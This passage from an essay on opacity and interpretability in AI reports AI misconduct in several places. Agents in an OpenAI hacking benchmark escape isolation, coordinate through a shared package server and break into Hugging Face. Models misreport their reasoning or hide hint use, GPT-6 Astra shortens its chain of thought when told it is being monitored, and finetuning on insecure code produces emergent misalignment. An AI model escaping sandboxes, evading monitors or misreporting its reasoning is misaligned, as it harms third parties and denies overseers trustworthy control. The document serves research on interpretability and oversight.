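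These results rule out each characteristic as the whole explanation, but a network could still be combining many weak signs. If the signs were independent and normally distributed within each group, about 35 of them with an AUC of 0.61 each would give a combined AUC of 0.95. In that case, a radiologist looking for a single revealing feature would not find one.

William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the technical settings for taking and processing X-rays partly explain how AI models predict a patient's race from them. In two popular chest X-ray datasets, these settings influenced the models' predictions, partly because of biases in the datasets themselves. He also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease more often in underserved groups by adjusting for differences in the settings, without using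 patients' race. Lotter thinks many factors probably contribute to the models' ability to predict race.

Reading the weights could not have settled this. Even if someone had traced a prediction to the contrast along the edges of the ribs, the weights would not show whether that contrast came from patients' bodies or from the settings of the machine. Creel counts how people collected the data as part of run transparency for a similar reason. Her example is software that uses arrest records to predict reoffending. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased, but nobody could find the cause from the code alone.

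### Whether an opaque model can give understanding

Scientists want models to help them understand things as well as predict them. Some philosophers argue that an opaque model can't do this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a phenomenon by means of a model, a scientist must be able to explain the phenomenon.
2. Explaining it requires identifying the factors that produce it and how they are related.
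3. If a model is opaque, the scientist can't identify the factors that produce its output or how they are related.
4. Therefore an opaque model can't give the scientist understanding of the phenomenon.

Creel defends a version of premise 2 for mechanistic explanations, which must identify parts and the causal relations between them. She notes that only some leading accounts of explanation require explanations to do this. Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, because opacity comes in degrees and a scientist may know some of the relevant factors.

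The argument also has a gap. Premise 2 is about what produces the phenomenon, but premise 3 is about what produces the model's output. The conclusion follows only if a scientist must know how the model produced its output to learn from it what produces the phenomenon.

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) challenges this assumption. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods become segregated even though residents have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. Programmers can write the model in many ways, and people can learn from it without knowing which one was used. But to apply it to a real city, they need evidence that residents there behave like this. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty".

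She compares a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one meant to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both are opaque in much the same way, so opacity can't explain why we learn more from the cancer model. Doctors have independent evidence that a skin lesion's appearance is related to cancer, while the evidence connecting faces to orientation is much weaker.

The X-ray studies support Sullivan, since even a full account of the network's calculations would leave open whether it was detecting anatomy or hospital practice. But the studies also show how opacity can stop people from finding the missing evidence. Lotter could test the image settings because he had some idea of what the networks might be responding to, and without that he would not have known what evidence to collect. Sullivan accepts that people need some high-level knowledge of how a model works.

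Eamon Duede (2023) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does no harm when scientists use a network to find an idea and then justify the idea independently. In one of his examples, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. They looked at which inputs influenced the prediction most, and this suggested a relationship between the properties. Their first conjecture was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem. The proof does not rely on the network, so a reader can accept it without trusting the network.

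Duede's reply doesn't help when a network's output is the main reason for believing something, such as when a hospital has no other test for a disease. A good record with earlier patients gives some independent support, unless the network relied on something specific to those patients' hospital, as the model that learned from watermarks did.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They are a good test of these replies because only some came with computer-checked proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results followed one procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, on average.

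Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Duede's reply works well for these, because anyone who trusts Lean can know the formal statement is true without knowing anything about the model's weights.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. A mistake in a definition could likewise make an important theorem apply to nothing. A mismatch between the formal statement and the manuscript's claim is the nearest equivalent in mathematics to Sullivan's missing link, and reading the model's weights would not fix it.

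Where there is no Lean version, the manuscript is the justification, and mathematicians have to check it. They can do this even though the model is opaque, because the argument is on the page, but there are hundreds of manuscripts and checking takes time. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to correct citations or statements rather than proofs. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, but this counts only the serious errors that people found within a day.

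The number of problems attempted also matters more for the unchecked manuscripts. Suppose a hypothetical model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. About 37 proofs would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten of the convincing ones. The model's failures on other problems don't weaken a proof that has passed a complete machine check.

Knowing that a theorem holds is different from knowing why. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A computer can check this by algebra, because adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². A drawing can make the reason easier to see. Adding 2*n* + 1 dots along two adjacent sides of an *n*-by-*n* square of dots, including the corner between them, makes the next larger square. Both methods justify the result, but many people would find the idea in the drawing easier to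 reuse.

Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't resolve this concern, because Lean checks whether each step is valid, not whether the proof contains an idea people can use elsewhere. But mathematicians may be able to extract such an idea by studying and simplifying the proof, which doesn't require access to the model.

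Even a clear proof would not show how the model found it. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results.

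More summaries might still not reveal how the model found the proofs. OpenAI had released "a model's narration of its thinking process" with each solution in an earlier set of results, in words thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Like a chain of thought, such a narration may not match the calculations that led to the proof. A finished manuscript can be even further removed from the search. For example, people edited the one on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read.

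Mathematicians who only want to know whether a theorem is true don't need to know how a model found the proof, because a proof checker can verify it. But no proof checker can confirm that everything the same model does is acceptable when an operator gives it control of a server. Knowing how the model reaches its results could help the operator predict when it will take a harmful shortcut, which a collection of correct theorems would not show.

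## Tracing a result through the network and back to training

An operator trying to predict an AI's next harmful shortcut would want to know which steps inside the network produced the last one and how training led to those steps. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out how a network's internal numbers produce its outputs. Many of their methods are counterfactual tests, like editing a prompt to see whether the output changes, except that the researchers change numbers inside the network while it runs.

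### Features

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but each unit's output, called its activation, changes with the input. Activations are hard to interpret one unit at a time because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) mentions superposition as a likely reason. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

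Suppose a network uses two units to represent "cat" as (1, 0), "tax" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is −0.5 for both tax and rain, so it has no single meaning, but the two values together identify the concept. This works well as long as the network rarely has to represent several of the concepts at once.

A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Ameisen and colleagues find features by training a second network to imitate part of the original, with a penalty for using many features at once. Their largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most, so a label like "Texas" is a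 person's interpretation, and the feature may also respond to other things.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is to switch it off and see whether the answer changes, which is called ablation. Thompson did something similar when he held cells of his circuit at a constant value. But *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying models that score answers, notes that setting activations to zero can put a language model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A wrong answer may then come from the unusual state rather than from losing the component's normal function.

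Activation patching reduces this problem by giving a component the activations it had on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but researchers replace one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.

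If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Often the answer changes only partly. Researchers can measure this with logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patching effect is

(LD in patched run − LD in corrupted run) ÷ (LD in clean run − LD in corrupted run)

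which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. In the made-up example below, "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. The last column applies the same formula to the probability of "Paris" instead of LD.

| Run | LD | Patching effect | Probability of "Paris" | Effect measured by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| Corrupted | −3.0 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
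| Component A patched | 2.6 | 0.80 | 93% | 0.95 |
| Component B patched | −2.3 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.05 |

For component A, this is (2.6 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.8. Using probability instead makes A look almost sufficient by itself and halves B's apparent effect, because the same shift in logits changes a probability more when the two answers are close. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends including a measure such as logit difference.

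The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components each carry enough information to produce "Paris", patching either into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting only one in the clean run doesn't change it, much as removing one of Alice's reasons for giving to charity didn't change her decision.

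Results can also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the landmark with a similar one and adding random noise to the model's representation of it. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the effect look two to five times as concentrated in certain layers. In another task, a smaller GPT-2 model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and the two methods identified different components as important. Under noise, one component seemed to harm performance, although earlier research had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings and recommend replacement, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

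Patching also can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both landmark prompts ask for a location, so components that respond to this will have similar activations in both runs, and swapping those activations will have little effect.

### Attribution graphs

Patching one component at a time doesn't show how components work together. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular token and how strongly they affected each other. Ameisen and colleagues produce one as follows:

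1. They replace some of the model's layers with features trained to imitate them. The result is called a replacement model.
2. For the prompt they are studying, they add corrections wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information from one token to another.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on later features and on the output.
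4. They remove features and connections that contribute little. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They suppress or add features in the original model to check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The direct effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

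where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection in the replacement model. The effects on a feature add up. For example, if two features have activations of 3 and 2, and connections of 0.5 and −0.4 to a third, their effects are 1.5 and −0.8. The total of 0.7 activates the third feature only if it exceeds that feature's threshold.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph included a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it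 had used the state as an intermediate step rather than just recalling a sentence about Dallas.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model calculated 36 + 59. Most people learn to add the last digits, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph instead contained two main paths that worked in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
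- The other worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95. The estimate doesn't need to be exact, because 95 is the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

The second path relies on what the researchers call lookup-table features, which respond to particular pairs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs this middle step because a feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. A feature that tried to recognise a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers would have to activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the combined inputs from those two problems are the same as those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too,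 so the feature would also activate for a sum of 4 or 6. The two-sensor alarm described earlier needs its middle units for the same reason.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but had little effect on the size estimate. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. However, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The results therefore support the separation between the paths better than any exact account of how they combine.

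Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers found the same addition features active in this conversation and no sign of the method the model described. The explanation was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but it left out the estimate and included a carry that doesn't appear in the graph.

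Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model separately learned to add and to explain addition. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. This process doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the method, so the model could give a false account of its method without intending to deceive.

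The two addition paths are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is informal, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what users ask, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour researchers understand.

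There are other reasons to treat the graphs with caution. The largest replacement model built for a smaller language model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, although the researchers had excluded easy cases where the original was very confident. Corrections added for each prompt make the outputs match, but the two models may still produce them in different ways. When researchers changed an activation in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more and more in the layers after that. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another, which is sometimes the most important step.

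### How often models admit to using a hint

Tracing can reveal when a chain of thought doesn't match the process behind an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate cos(23423), which it couldn't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. They told it that someone had worked this out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it worked backwards from 4 ÷ 5, and suppressing the features involved made it less likely to write 0.8. When the prompt suggested a different final answer, the model's working led to that answer. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and gave the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested.

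Tracing individual answers like this is too slow to measure how often it happens. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a simpler test of faithfulness, which is how closely a stated explanation matches the process that produced the result. Researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had chosen answer A. When a model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

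On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For hints worded as if the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hints for brevity.

Training the model to make better use of its chain of thought improved faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they admitted it in under 2% of cases. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

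Anthropic acknowledges that these tasks were contrived and that the models didn't need a chain of thought to answer them. A model can use a hint to pick answer A without writing down any reasoning. Carrying out a long calculation or planning an attack is harder without writing out some of the steps, so the results cast more doubt on monitoring for small influences on an answer than on monitoring for complicated plans.

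Later tests found higher rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that R1 admitted to relying on hints in 66.6% of cases, averaged across five types of hint, with rates from 31.0% to 87.8% depending on the type. Across all the models tested, the average was lowest, at 34.2%, when the hint came from pressure to be consistent. These results don't show that R1 has become more honest since Anthropic's test, because *Lie to Me* left out one type of hint and used a Claude Sonnet model to judge the chains of thought, and a different judge can classify the same text differently. A model's faithfulness rate therefore means little without the details of the test.

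It also matters whether the operator reads the chain of thought or only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models with published weights. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. An operator who read only the answers would have missed two thirds of the cases, and reading the chains of thought as well would have reduced that to about one in eight. This result may look better than the others because acknowledging a hint is easier than admitting that the answer depended on it.

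Models also take shortcuts without any hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which models used clearly illogical steps without saying so. To test whether the same models could recognise these steps, researchers asked them to check the solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking turned off, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed an illogical step. The paper interprets this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its success partly reflects a tendency to flag most solutions. Recognising an error afterwards also doesn't prove that the model recognised it while writing.

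### GPT-6 Astra and what models leave unwritten

For safety, operators often care less about whether a chain of thought is completely faithful than about its monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. A chain of thought that wrongly describes how a model adds numbers could still reveal a plan to delete a log.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with previous models, according to the system card quoted by Gizmodo. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. But shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the decrease, because Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted by The Stack.

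OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. That is reassuring about how often Astra misbehaves, but a monitor matters most when other tests have missed a problem. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

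Changes in how developers build models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported experts' concerns about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computing before it writes the next token. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they were not necessarily saying that it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

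Interpretability research might eventually help recover some of what a model does not write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how changing an internal activation would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that this identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never writes them.

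The researchers call these representations the J-space. They argue that it works like a global workspace, a proposed part of human cognition that makes a small amount of information available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. They report that a model can describe what is in its J-space, hold a concept there on request, and use the contents for intermediate reasoning steps it doesn't write down.

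If the lens found the concept of sabotage while a model wrote about routine maintenance, an operator would have a reason to investigate. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that the model was behaving well, because the lens detects concepts that the model could put into words, and most of the model's processing may not involve such concepts. The estimate of "near 92" in the addition example could be part of this other processing, which would explain why Claude didn't report it, but this is speculation. Despite the comparison with human cognition, the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out.

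### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a well-tested explanation of a network may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation, which would be impossible for a language model.

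They examined two ways of explaining a network. One starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then works out what each unit in it does. The other starts with a possible algorithm and looks for internal activity that behaves like the algorithm's steps. To test this match, researchers change the activity and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Neither approach gave a unique answer:

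- Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.
- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network under the causal test.
- A single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

If a network contains two separate paths that each calculate the right answer, either path can reproduce the network's behaviour by itself. Interpretations can also vary because nothing in a network specifies what its numbers mean. For example, a unit might give a high output only when both its inputs are high. It calculates "and" if high means "true", but "or" if low means "true", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The meanings of the network's inputs and outputs are usually fixed, but researchers have to choose the meanings for its internal units.

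Arguably, an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two accounts make the same correct predictions about what a model will do, and about what will happen when researchers change it, an operator can use either. But accounts that agree on every tested case can still differ on new ones, as Bellot and colleagues' causal models did.

Another reply is to require more tests. Méloux and colleagues mention a framework in which an explanation must meet several complementary criteria. Testing both sufficiency and necessity, for example, would show that neither of the two redundant paths is the whole mechanism. Extra tests rule out more explanations but may still leave more than one.

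The networks in these experiments were also tiny, and it isn't clear how far the result applies to large ones. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which could rule out many explanations that work for a simple logical function. But it also has far more units and possible circuits, too many for anyone to list and check. It is reasonable to treat a proposed circuit as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts something that its rivals don't.

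### Which training examples mattered

None of these methods explains why a network has the mechanism it does. The ideal way to find out is to remove part of the training data, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large model's training data would take too much computation. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

Let *θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss over the training data, and let *f* be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of a training example *z* on *f* is

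*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇*L*, which describes how the loss on this example changes with each weight. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives with respect to the weights, and it describes the curvature of the average loss over all the data. The inverse of *H* gives the shift in the weights that results from counting the example slightly more. ∇*f* then converts that shift into a change in behaviour. A positive influence means the example increased *f*. Removing one of *n* examples should change *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*n*.

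For example, suppose a model with one weight learns to predict a number by minimising half the squared error on the examples 2, 4 and 9. The best weight is their average, 5. For this model, *H* is 1, and the influence of the 9 on the prediction is −(5 − 9) = 4. The formula therefore estimates that removing the 9 would change the prediction by −4/3, or about −1.33. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the true change is −2. The estimate is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be within 0.1% of the true change.

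For a language model, *H* is far too big to calculate directly. With 70 billion weights, it would have about 4.9 × 10²¹ entries and take up roughly ten billion terabytes at two bytes per entry. Researchers therefore use approximations that ignore most interactions between weights. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used one on models with tens of billions of weights. ∇*L* also takes a lot of computation, because it has to be calculated separately for each candidate example. Searching the entire training set would involve much of the work of training on it again, so researchers usually choose a smaller set of likely examples first.

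The formula also assumes that training has found the best possible weights and that a small change to the data will shift them only slightly. Training a large network doesn't meet these conditions exactly, so a high score is a reason to test an example rather than proof that it caused the behaviour. Reinforcement learning poses another problem because it has no fixed list of examples. The model produces its own attempts, so changing one reward early in training would also change what it tries later.

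### Insecure code and broader bad behaviour

Even when researchers know exactly which examples they added, the effect can surprise them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a finished model, further training on thousands of programming requests with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because nothing in the new training data expressed such views.

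The bad code alone didn't cause the broad misalignment. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. This copy didn't become broadly misaligned, so the difference must have come from the context. It is helpful to give a student a flawed example on request, but not to slip the same flaw into a customer's program.

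The researchers also compared the model with copies trained to comply with harmful requests, and those copies behaved differently. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Its broader misalignment also appeared mainly with that phrase, so an operator who tested the model without it could have missed the problem.

Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism by comparing a model's features before and after this type of training. Several features had become more active. The most important one also responded to quotations from villains and other immoral characters in ordinary text, and they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity in the original model produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned model made such answers less common.

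This suggests how training on one task can affect many others. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including some who would harm a customer. Training it to write insecure code without warning the user could strengthen whatever makes its output resemble theirs, rather than teach it a rule only about code. The educational version gives no reason to favour such a character. The evidence that the feature affects misalignment is strong, because the researchers both strengthened and weakened it. But they chose the label "persona" by reading examples, and another account of the feature could pass the same tests. The experiments also don't fully explain why training strengthened this feature instead of changing only how the model writes code.

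Lindsey and colleagues studied another model whose broader habits came from known training. Samuel Marks and colleagues had given it a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which are AI systems that score answers during training. They trained it on fictional reports about these biases, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to exploit other biases from the reports too. For example, it added a rhyme about its own poem because, according to the reports, reward models gave higher scores for this.

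Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format from the same texts, it was active in only one. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability that the model would add the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. This shows that researchers can sometimes find a mechanism that a model has learned not to mention, though in this case they already knew what they were looking for.

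The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, a habit its developers had rewarded directly. It did this mostly through a different mechanism, in which features for recipes promoted chocolate without involving the bias features. One training process can therefore produce both a general tendency and a separate habit that looks like an example of it.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

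OpenAI had to work out why its models mentioned goblins so often after the behaviour had already appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 and looked at which conversations contained the word. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

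The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have explained some of this. But OpenAI also suspected the model's training, and compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If the words had not affected the reward, one would expect a figure closer to half.

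OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop could then have strengthened the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. Some of the model's outputs became examples for later training, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

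Evidence from several stages of training and use suggests that the reward caused the goblin mentions. However, OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to train two models that differ only in whether they received the reward. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this mainly shows that the personality's prompt had triggered them. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples that mentioned the creatures. If future models stop talking about goblins, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed.

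GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. The instruction changes what the model writes but not its weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without it.

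## A case examined: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI could use its own training records to find out where the goblins came from. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had much less information when an intruder broke into its servers in July 2026. Its staff could see many of the intruder's actions, but not who or what was behind them.

### Identifying the intruder

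Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". It reported that the intruder carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and that its control channel moved itself around on public services. The software appeared to be built on a framework for AI agents that do security research.

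Hugging Face did not publish its logs with this statement or explain how it had ruled out a person directing the agents. A script can also carry out thousands of actions, so the claim that an AI was responsible depended largely on the resemblance to an agent framework, which readers could not check.

The company did not know which model the intruder had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither was right; the source was a developer testing its own models.

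According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to an internal test that used ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, but nothing yet connected the test with Hugging Face.

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The matching credentials were not enough to prove the connection, because the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another intruder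 could have found them too. But Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, and an unrelated attacker would have been very unlikely to leave both.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one used only for research, had carried out the intrusion during a test with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The prompts, which outside investigators later examined, told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability in its assigned target.

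The source of the intrusion is therefore very firmly established. Two companies' separate records agree, and OpenAI had a strong interest in finding a different culprit.

### Reconstructing the path

In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages. From 8 July some of them used it as a message board, and they also found a way through it to the internet.

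On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used a malicious dataset to extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and later ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of servers. OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and the outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

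Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct its side of these events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reports that this took hours rather than days. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used and compared them with its own server logs. The total excludes any actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

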